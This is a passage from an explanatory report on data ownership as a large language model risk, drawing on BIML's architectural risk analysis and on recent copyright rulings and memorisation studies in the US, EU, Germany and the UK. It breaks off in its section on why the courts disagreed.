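# Data Ownership as a Large Language Model Risk in BIML's Architectural Analysis

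## Where data ownership sits in BIML's risk analysis

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) ranked data ownership among the top ten risks in its January 2024 security analysis of large language models. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by other people, who may hold rights in it and may never have agreed to its use. Some may have a claim against the company that built the model, or against a business that sells something made with the model.

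BIML is a small think tank in Berryville, Virginia. Gary McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Richie Bonett and Katie McMahon founded it in 2019, according to its press release *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024). McGraw is a software security researcher, and Figueroa had directed a machine-intelligence laboratory at an intelligence contractor. Bonett is an engineer at the internet company Verisign, and McMahon was a vice-president at the music-recognition company Shazam. In keeping with these engineering and technology backgrounds, BIML treats data ownership as something that can go wrong in how a system is built.

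### Models, training data and copyright

A large language model learns to process and generate text by extracting patterns from vast amounts of training data, according to the textbook chapter *Data Protection and Large Language Models*. During training, software shows the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The software then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word slightly more likely. After many repetitions, the weights determine what the model produces. The law firm Sidley (2026) notes that a trained system generally no longer needs direct access to its training dataset.

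Few companies can afford to do this at scale. In *Interview with Gary McGraw*, McGraw and Farrow (2024) discuss BIML's estimate that building OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $63 million, almost all of it for running computers. McGraw also cites a published figure of at least $100 million for a typical large model. So most businesses build on a foundation model, a large model that one company has trained on very broad data and that others adapt or rent.

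The need for broad training data also makes ownership hard to avoid. Farrow asked McGraw whether one could train a model on Virginia state law alone. McGraw answered that every written Virginia case would be a "data puddle", nowhere near enough, and that companies had instead scraped the entire internet. He added that nobody knew how small a dataset could be and still work. A developer that needs that much text cannot write it all or buy it from one seller, so it has to use the work of millions of people who have no relationship with it.

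Copyright is the right most often at stake. An author gets it automatically by writing something original, and it gives the author, or a publisher who has acquired it, control over copying, adapting and distributing the work. It protects the words but not the facts or ideas in them. Training involves copying because a developer has to put a page on its own machines before a model can learn from it. It is much less clear whether the finished model is itself a copy or an adaptation.

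"Ownership" is a loose term here because one web page can be subject to several people's rights at once. Sidley observes that a developer may own its dataset while publishers, creators or database providers still own the material in it, and that contracts may separately govern the use of models derived from it. Personal data is also subject to privacy law.

### Nine components, four of them hidden

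BIML found the risk through an architectural risk analysis, in which analysts examine a system's design for what can go wrong before considering particular bugs or attacks. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) explain the method by referring to the early years of software security, when hackers found bugs, vendors patched them, and hardly anyone asked why the software was so bad. They wanted machine learning to skip that stage. They draw a generic system as a set of connected components and list the risks in each, then consider the whole system and choose the ten risks that matter most.

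BIML's generic system has nine components. The 2020 analysis maps them onto Google's neural translation system, and the 2024 work sorts them by whether the vendor of a language model hides them.

| Component | In Google's translation system | Inside a language model vendor's black box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw data in the world | Wikipedia, news sites and internal Google datasets | No |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences across two languages and splitting words into pieces | Yes |
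| Datasets | The sentence pairs, divided into training and test sets | Yes |
| Learning algorithm | An encoder network, an attention module and a decoder network | Yes |
| Evaluation | Repeated scoring of translations on a standard measure | Yes |
| Inputs | A sentence in the source language | No |
| Model | Millions of learned weights and other settings | No |
| Inference algorithm | Google Translate, as the public meets it | No |
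| Outputs | A sentence in the target language | No |

BIML calls the part that the vendor decides on and does not show the "black box". Vendors "just say, 'Here's the box'," McGraw said in Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*.

The important boundary for ownership is between the first two rows. Raw data is outside the box because anyone can look at the web, but dataset assembly, which includes choosing which parts of the web to copy, is inside. A novelist who sees her book on a pirate site has no way to find out whether a vendor's software collected it. The problem is older than chatbots. In the translation example, McGraw and colleagues remark that Google had not made the sources of its data "crystal clear".

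The 2020 analysis listed 78 risks for machine learning in general. The 2024 analysis applies the method only to language models and lists 81, ten of which BIML marks as the most important. McGraw said in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) that 23 of the 81 relate directly to the black box. That is 28% of the list, though this share doesn't measure how dangerous those risks are. McGraw described them as decisions that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta make "on your behalf without you even knowing what the risks are".

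The Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers threat modelling (the wider practice of working out in advance what can go wrong with a system), described BIML's 2020 risks as hard to work with and gave their lack of specificity as the first reason. But a later post on the blog called BIML's language model analysis helpful for thinking about what can go wrong while someone trains a model, which is BIML's main focus.

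### What BIML says about ownership

While going through the top ten with McGraw, Farrow described data ownership in terms of lawsuits. People and corporations were suing AI companies because they believed the companies had trained models on their books, articles or other data, and that someone could extract that data from the models. Farrow recalled a 2023 talk in which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini extracted almost exact copies of paintings from image models, and supposed that the same could be done with text. McGraw replied that Carlini had done so and published a paper on it.

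Complaints about data ownership can concern either the data a model was trained on or the text it outputs, and the two need different evidence. A model could have been trained on stolen books and never output a sentence from them. Even if the developer paid for every book, the model might still reproduce one for a user, which the licence may well not have allowed.

BIML had raised the underlying problem four years earlier as raw:4:legal, the fourth risk in its list for raw data. It warned that public data sources may contain material that is "in some way legally encumbered", meaning subject to somebody's legal right or to a legal duty. McGraw and colleagues give three examples. The obvious one is copyrighted material collected along with everything else. They call the second, child sexual abuse material, more insidious because it is never legal. The third is data that must be deleted, for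 example after a request under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

Deleting a person's data from a trained model is harder than deleting it from an ordinary database, where an administrator can find the person's row and erase it. All the training examples adjust the same weights, so nobody can simply subtract one person's contribution afterwards. The only sure method McGraw and colleagues offer is to remove the person's data from the dataset and retrain from scratch, which they describe as expensive and often infeasible.

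BIML argues that because training always encodes the input data in the model in some way, the weights "may end up being legally encumbered as well". If that is right, the legal problem extends beyond the vendor's dataset to anyone who uses the model, because other people have rights in the model itself.

The "may" is important, however, because a novelist does not automatically have a right in a model that encodes the novel. A table of the novel's word counts also encodes it in some way, but copyright would not normally cover the table, because it holds facts about the book and none of its prose. The argument also needs the premise that enough of the protected expression survives in the weights, which the 2020 entry does not supply. Deletion duties would need a different premise, since privacy law concerns information about a person rather than prose.

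McGraw and colleagues divide their top risks into those that come from an attacker's intentional actions and those that come from an intrinsic design flaw, which emerges when well-meaning engineers get something wrong. Data poisoning, where someone plants material to corrupt a model, is the first kind. Data ownership is the second kind and doesn't require an attacker, since a scraper that copies a million copyrighted pages is working as its designers intended. An attacker can still make matters worse by coaxing a model into reciting a book. The recitation is evidence that the book was in the training data, which may previously have been only a suspicion, and it may also give the attacker a copy of the text.

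BIML's top ten risks for 2020 did not include data ownership. The closest entry was data confidentiality, the risk that sensitive information gets built into a model and leaks out. Ownership was on the list by 2024, probably in large part because of the lawsuits Farrow mentioned. The scale of training data may also be a major reason, since a company that trains a model on the internet has to consider the rights of far more outside people than one that trains on its own records.

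### A customer-service tool on a rented model

Suppose a furniture retailer wants software that answers customers' questions. It rents a foundation model from a vendor, writes instructions for it, connects it to the product manuals and puts it on the website. The retailer has trained nothing. But it now depends on a series of decisions that the vendor took, perhaps years before:

- which websites, books and databases to copy, and whether to buy, license or simply scrape them;
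- whether to leave out material whose owners had objected;
- how hard to look for illegal material, pirated copies and personal data, and what to do on finding them;
- what to do about a deletion request that arrives after training has finished;
- whether to test the model for reciting its training text, and how much recitation to accept;
- whose conversations to use when refining the model's behaviour.

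The retailer cannot inspect any of these unless the vendor chooses to disclose them. Testing the finished tool is of limited help, because staff could spend a week trying to make it recite a famous novel, fail, and still not know whether the novel was in the training data. In the interview, McGraw makes the broader point that nobody can achieve security by testing from outside. The retailer cannot easily shop around either. jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces BIML's summary, in which BIML complains that users have no useful metrics for choosing one model over another.

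The retailer may train the model further on its old customer chats. Because this training starts from the vendor's weights, the inherited questions remain, and new ones arise. Gradient Flow's *What your base model doesn’t protect you from* lists the new questions for support logs: where they came from, what rights apply and whether the company collected them with appropriate consent. It suggests recording each dataset's source, licence terms and permitted use, and warns that further training can make a model memorise examples more readily than the original training did. Data can also pass from customer to vendor. Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models* cautions that a careless customer may accept terms that let the vendor train on the customer's data.

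The tool's answers also raise ownership questions. Aalto University's *Data copyright and ownership*, a course for non-lawyers, separates three issues: whether an output qualifies for copyright at all, how the vendor's contract allocates any rights in it, and whether using it affects someone else's rights. The retailer can read the contract, but it can only guess whether an answer borrows from someone else's text because it doesn't know what was in the training data.

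### Whether this is a security risk at all

A security engineer might object that data ownership is a matter for lawyers. Security usually means stopping an adversary from stealing data, corrupting a system or knocking it offline. A copyright claim involves none of these attacks, and technical defenses such as firewalls can't resolve it.

The best-known list in the field, the OWASP (2026) Top 10 for LLM Applications, seems consistent with this view. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community organisation, released the current edition on 3 August 2026 and describes it as grounded in thousands of real incidents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the entries in rank order. The first five are prompt injection (smuggling instructions into the text a model reads), sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), supply chain,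 and the poisoning of data or models. The lower five cover runaway use of computing resources, misinformation, the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings (the numerical form in which software stores text for searching), and careless handling of model output. Ownership has no entry of its own. A dispute over the licence of a bought-in model or dataset would fit best under supply chain, and the recitation of private text under sensitive information disclosure.

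Researchers have had similar priorities. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024), a survey of work on the language model supply chain, sorted papers by the type of risk they addressed. Security accounted for 54.2% of the papers and legal risks, including copyright and licence disputes, for 13.0%. The survey treated the gap as a sign that legal risks had been neglected, not as proof that they are small.

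Other catalogues do include ownership. IBM's AI risk atlas has entries for data usage rights and for the ownership of generated content. OWASP has a separate guide, the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, with a section on copyright infringement. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* lists "unauthorized training data" alongside data poisoning as a risk of collecting data, and tells developers to establish whether training on a dataset is permissible. Google's primer counts most against the objection because it is security advice from a company that sells models.

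Much of the disagreement between BIML and OWASP over data ownership stems from their different audiences. OWASP's Top 10 is for people who build applications, and they can do very little about what data a vendor scraped. BIML analyses the whole system, including the parts the application builder never sees. The absence of data ownership from OWASP's list is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant.

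BIML replies that security is an emergent property of a whole system, and that "No system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure". Many of the risks it identifies therefore have as much to do with solid engineering as with thwarting attacks. As stated, this argument is too broad, because it would make any engineering fault a security risk.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. If a court or regulator made the vendor withdraw its model, the retailer's tool would stop working just as if someone had attacked it, and availability is a security concern by any definition. The remedy is also partly engineering. Lawyers can argue about what a licence permits, but the people who assemble the dataset need to record where each item came from as they collect it. The same record would help to trace a poisoned page. It would not explain how the model works, as McGraw concedes to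 Farrow, but it would give "some idea about what the machine became".

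## Whether developers may copy protected works for training

BIML warns that public data may be "legally encumbered." For copyright, that depends on which copies a developer makes and whether it has a legal basis for each one. A developer copies even a single novel several times. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the usual sequence as copying the content into a dataset, formatting it, and processing it during training and testing. Judge William Alsup gave a more detailed account in his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that Andrea Bartz and two other writers brought against the company behind the Claude chatbot.

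### From download to training

The table follows a book or article through these steps, and adds the copying that some chatbots do later, when they answer a question.

| Step | What the developer copies | What it has to justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring | A web page, an e-book file or a scan of a printed page | Taking the work from that source; BitTorrent software may also upload pieces of the book to strangers |
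| Storing | The same file, often in a general library | Keeping it, possibly for purposes other than training |
| Selecting | A working copy for one training set | Use in training |
| Cleaning | A version without headers, footers and page numbers | Use in training |
| Tokenising | The text as a sequence of numbers | Use in training |
| Training | Brief copies in computer memory, many times over | Use in training |
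| Finished model | Whatever text the weights retain | Disputed, because the weights may not be a copy at all |
| Answering | A web page that the chatbot fetches to answer a user | Copying at that moment, whatever happened in training |

An owner's permission can cover all of these copies at once. Without it, the developer needs a legal exception for each copy, and an exception for one does not automatically cover the others. A developer could lawfully buy an e-book and still have no right to train on it. It could also have the right to train on a book but not to download it from a pirate site, which is roughly what Judge Alsup ruled in the case against Anthropic.

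### The four fair use factors

In the United States the exception is fair use. The Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh together:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. It helps the copier if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not merely replace the original.
- The nature of the work. Novels and poems get stronger protection than factual writing.
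- How much of the work the copier took.
- The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Two of the fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount copied, seem to weigh against training on novels, because novels are highly creative and the developer copies them whole. Judges have given these factors little weight so far, since a model learns better from whole books than from excerpts and the public cannot read copies that stay on the developer's machines. The main dispute is over the other two factors, the purpose of the copying and its effect on markets for the novels.

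Developers say that training is transformative because the model learns patterns in language, which copyright does not protect and which are not what people buy novels for. OpenAI made this argument in an October 2026 brief, maintaining that pretraining (the main stage of training, on general text) on news articles was transformative, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

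Copyright owners claim two kinds of lost income. The first is the licence fees that developers would have paid to copy their works. This argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court is trying to decide. The second kind of loss is sales lost through market dilution. For example, a model trained on romance novels helps people produce thousands of new ones, which take sales from the originals without copying a sentence of them.

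### Where the Bartz and Kadrey judges disagreed

Alsup and another federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, ruled two days apart in June 2025. Chhabria's case was *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued over Meta's Llama models. Both judges found that training was highly transformative, refused to count lost training fees as market harm, and ruled that the training before them was fair use, but their reasons conflict.

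Alsup rejected the dilution argument, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books. In his view, copyright protects authors against people who copy their expression but has never protected them against competition from new and original writing. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if they had.

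Chhabria called the schoolchildren comparison inapt because one person using a language model, unlike a child, can produce countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. He thought this market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, so training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He said Meta won only because these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. They had relied instead on lost licensing fees and on Llama's ability to recite their books, but the evidence showed that it could reproduce no more than about fifty words of any of them.

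Chhabria's reading fits the statute better, because the text refers to the effect of the use on the market and does not limit that effect to sales lost to copies. Alsup's view has more tradition supporting it, since the purpose of copyright is to encourage new books. But dilution is hard to prove. An author would need to show that her sales fell, trace the fall to competing machine-written books, and answer the objection that Llama would produce much the same romance novels if her own book had never been in the dataset. The usual answer is that courts consider what would happen if everyone copied in this way, which makes the single book matter less. No author had presented Chhabria with such a case.

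### Why pirated sources got separate treatment

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup judged each of these uses separately from training. He found the scanning fair because Anthropic had paid for each book and the digital file replaced the paper one. He did not excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had put in a permanent, general-purpose library and kept even when it had decided not to train on them. He considered the library a separate use that was not transformative. He added that buying a copy later would not excuse having pirated it, though it might affect damages.

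Meta had also used pirate collections, but Chhabria reached a different result because he treated the download as a step towards training and judged it by that final purpose. He considered the pirate source relevant, for instance if Meta's downloading had helped keep the pirate sites going, but not decisive. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them by BitTorrent.

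So even the proposition many people take from *Bartz*, that piracy is unlawful regardless of how the copies are later used, rests on how one trial judge divided up the facts. A developer would still be unwise to rely on Chhabria's approach, given what Alsup's approach cost Anthropic.

### What the Bartz settlement paid for

Alsup sent the claims over the pirated library to trial and let the authors sue as a class, on behalf of everyone in the same position. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).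 Martínez-Olguín rejected some class members' objection that the sum was too small, as Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported.

US law lets a copyright owner who registered in time ask for statutory damages, a sum per work that the court or jury sets without proof of actual loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000, and the ceiling rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 works, the ordinary range would total $361.5 million to $14.46 billion, and the ceiling for wilful infringement would be $72.3 billion.

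| Basis | Per work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $361.5 million |
| Settlement | about $3,112 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.46 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

The settlement is thus about four times the minimum a jury could normally have awarded if Anthropic had lost on every book, and about 2% of the maximum. A range that wide could lead even a company confident about its training to settle. The authors also had reason to settle, since an appeal could have taken years and left them with nothing. Each author receives less than $3,112, because the lawyers' fees come out of the fund and authors often share the payment with their publishers.

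The 482,000 books are only about 7% of the seven million files. Many files were duplicates, and the class left out books without a timely copyright registration. Authors got nothing for books that Anthropic pirated but their publishers never registered.

The $3,000 per book was for taking and keeping pirated copies, since Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. The agreement releases Anthropic only from claims over past conduct, doesn't cover what Claude produces, and requires the company to destroy the pirated files. It gives Anthropic no licence for the future. Alsup also found that buying and scanning books was fair use. At an assumed price of $20 per second-hand copy, buying all 482,000 books would have cost under $10 million.

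### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

An appeals court has ruled on fair use in only one of these US disputes, which involved a much simpler system than Claude or Llama. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a legal question and the software returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. Thomson Reuters, whose Westlaw service does a similar job, sued over Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that its editors write above each opinion.

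The headnotes got into the training data through about 25,000 memos that a contractor wrote for Ross, according to Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor's staff used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they labelled "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In 2,243 instances, the trial judge found the question so close to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

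On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use. Although Ross's software never showed anyone a headnote, Ross lost because, in Montgomery-Reeves's words, it "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a highly similar purpose. Its executives hoped the tool would substitute for Westlaw, its advertisements compared the two, and some law firms did switch.

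The ruling weakens a defence that language model developers favour, that copying inside the system is harmless if none of the copied text appears in the output. But the court noted that Ross's system was not generative. A general-purpose model also does not compete with any one book the way Ross competed with Westlaw. The ruling bears more directly on specialised tools, such as a medical assistant trained on a publisher's summaries and sold to that publisher's hospital customers.

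Interest groups read the decision very differently. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes the position stated in the title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a form of words when there are very few ways to express the idea. It could obviously apply to a headnote that restates a judge's point of law in one sentence.

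Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the Third Circuit's decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. No appeals court had therefore reviewed Alsup's or Chhabria's reasoning by then, and the *Bartz* settlement ended that case before one could. The decision binds trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California or New York, where copyright owners have brought most of the large cases.

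### The New York Times case

The most important pending decision is in New York, where *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and other news publishers have joined with their own suits. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they were still waiting for it in early November 2026. The publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. If a court counted each work separately and found infringement, minimum statutory damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. That count is doubtful because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and OpenAI could argue that a day's newspaper is a compilation.

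The publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor fetching them to answer questions is fair use. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that they also deny having given an implied licence, meaning consent that a court infers from their putting the articles online. OpenAI answers that its expert found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, about one in 830,000. That figure helps OpenAI against the charge that ChatGPT replaces the newspaper by reproducing its articles, but it doesn't address dilution, where the competing text is new.

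The US government has sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Rijo notes that several of the outside briefs specifically argue against market dilution. The judge may well have to choose between Alsup's view and Chhabria's as a result. Any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which in 2015 let Google scan millions of whole books to make them searchable.

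### The European exception and its opt-out

European law gives copyright owners a broad right over copying, with specific exceptions. The right covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction", so even a copy that lasts a moment in memory needs an exception. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive provides one for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations", which is very close to how developers describe training. The exception covers commercial copying if the developer has lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out.

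A European news publisher can therefore refuse in advance to let developers copy its site, which no American publisher can be sure of doing. A developer that copies the site despite a valid opt-out loses the exception, however transformative the training. A US judge might take a publisher's refusal into account, but fair use doesn't require consent. But a European publisher that doesn't opt out has allowed the copying and gets no payment, and nobody has to weigh the effect on its sales.

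The EU Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether the exception covers the training of generative models, which has been an open question for years. The first case to reach it is *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, one of which published an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini chatbot, when asked to summarise the article, described a 25-metre pool and local objections to the plan, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued over both the chatbot's answers and the training. It relied on a special EU right that gives press publishers control over online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles.

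In his opinion of 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, called the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles (Szpunar, 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already described the link between the training question and the facts as "spurious at best". The difficulty here is BIML's black box, because Like Company could see Gemini's answers but not Google's dataset.

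Szpunar gave a view on training anyway, but warned that some of his remarks on the hypothetical questions were provisional. He accepted that training involves copying and concluded that the mining exception generally permits it. He also found no conflict with the international "three-step test", under which an exception must not interfere with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. This part of the opinion matters a good deal to European owners, who would probably have to make the dilution argument through that test.

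Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes Szpunar's limits on the exception. A developer may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. It must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, and Szpunar accepted robots.txt, the file that contains a website's instructions to automated visitors, as one. Szpunar is stricter than Chhabria on pirated books, because the source alone rules out the exception.

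Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on the chatbot's answers. When a chatbot fetches an article and reuses it, the provider may infringe if the software got past a paywall or another effective block. The provider may also infringe if the answer repeats the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, though anyone may repeat the facts. The dolphin summary does not appear to meet this test, since Gemini made much of it up. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) states that the opinion does not bind the judges, who have now begun their deliberations.

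### How much of BIML's risk the rulings settle

The rulings have settled more about how a developer should acquire data than about anything else. Pirated books were the costly part of *Bartz*, and Szpunar would exclude them from the European exception. Chhabria's more lenient approach is the main opposing authority, but even under it Meta still faced a claim over distribution. A developer can address this part of the risk by buying or licensing its copies and keeping the receipts. In Europe it also has to check for opt-outs, and in the Third Circuit it should not train a product on a direct competitor's material.

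The rulings have not settled whether training on lawfully acquired works is lawful in the United States. Two trial judges have allowed it, but one of them thinks better evidence would often change the result, and *The New York Times* may yet supply that evidence. Acquiring works lawfully does not reduce this risk, because market dilution would hurt an author just as much if the developer had paid for her book. None of these courts decided whether the weights are encumbered, as BIML suspects. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Claude's weights retained compressed copies of the books, and still found the training to be fair use.

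## What rights attach to the trained model and its outputs

McGraw and colleagues suspect that a model's weights may be legally encumbered. For copyright, this depends on whether the weights still contain an author's actual sentences. Researchers can measure how much of the text remains when a developer publishes its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models.

### How researchers measure memorisation

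A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To test whether it has memorised a passage, researchers feed it the opening and note the probability it gives to the correct next token. They then add that token to the text and repeat to the end of the passage. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the model would produce the whole continuation word for word.

Suppose the continuation is 50 tokens long and the model gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.986. The chance of an exact copy is then 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%. With a mean of 0.9, it is about 0.5%. A model that merely writes good English will sometimes predict an author's next token, but it is very unlikely to predict 50 in a row.

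Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers trained on. For each book, they took a stretch of 100 tokens, used the first half as the prompt and tested the model on the second half. They repeated this every ten characters, which made about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

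They counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it exactly. To check whether this threshold was too low, they also tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training. In one of these books, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely passage had a chance of about one in ten quadrillion. A passage that reaches 0.1% is therefore very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

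### How much of a book the weights retain

The results varied enormously. The table shows the share of each book's text that lies in passages the model had at least a 1% chance, or at least a 50% chance, of copying exactly. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least a 1% chance | At least a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
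| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, with some exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it regenerated the entire 304-page book almost verbatim.

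Popularity partly explains this, since web pages repeat passages from famous books many times. Training choices also matter. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Chinese models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% to 6%. Cooper and colleagues picked half of their sample by hand, partly for popularity, so the share of heavily memorised books is probably lower in Books3 as a whole than in the sample.

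The figures are also lower bounds. Llama 3.1 70B's measured memorisation of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% of the book with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

These measurements complicate Judge Chhabria's finding that Llama could reproduce no more than about fifty words of any plaintiff's book. The finding fits *Sandman Slim* well, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which was also in the case. The finding and the measurements can both be true, because this test supplies real text before each short passage and never requires the model to produce a long continuous one.

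Commercial chatbots can retain books as well. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

BIML's suspicion is therefore plausible for some books in some models. But its stated reason, that training always encodes the data in some way, is too broad. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table, yet they reproduced almost none of its prose.

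### GEMA v. OpenAI

In November 2025 two European courts considered whether a model contains copies of its training data, and reached opposite results within a week.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers had switched off web search and asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what a song's words were, and the chatbot returned recognisable lyrics. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data but argued that the lawyers had provoked the outputs.

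To show how easily a user could do this, OpenAI wrote thirteen riddles whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. One riddle asked for six times six, because a song in the case is called "36 Grad". The judges thought this helped GEMA, since its lawyers had not needed such riddles. They also ruled out chance because the lyrics were so long and complex.

The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. EU law covers reproduction in any form, and German courts ask whether the work is physically fixed in a form that people can perceive, with a device if necessary. An MP3 file that discards much of a recording is still a copy, as is a JPEG file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file. It therefore didn't matter to the judges that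 the lyrics existed only as probabilities, or that nobody could identify the weights that held them.

They also held that the text and data mining exception covers copies a developer makes while preparing a dataset, but not the copies that remain in the model. Advocate General Szpunar has since interpreted the exception more broadly for training in general.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The photo agency Getty sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because, it admitted, there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" that someone made elsewhere.

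Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty on much of this claim. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article" under the statute. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that she also treated downloads of the weights in the UK as importation, and thought that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it.

Getty lost because Smith held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and found that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy", in a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory reproduces. According to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), Getty had not tried to show that the weights contained any of its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

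### Why the courts disagreed, and the appeals

Most of the difference comes from the evidence. GEMA showed the judges that the model could output its lyrics, while Getty argued that it didn't need to show anything comparable. Smith's definition of a copy includes storage in any medium, so she might well have ruled differently on any photograph that someone could recover from Stable Diffusion.

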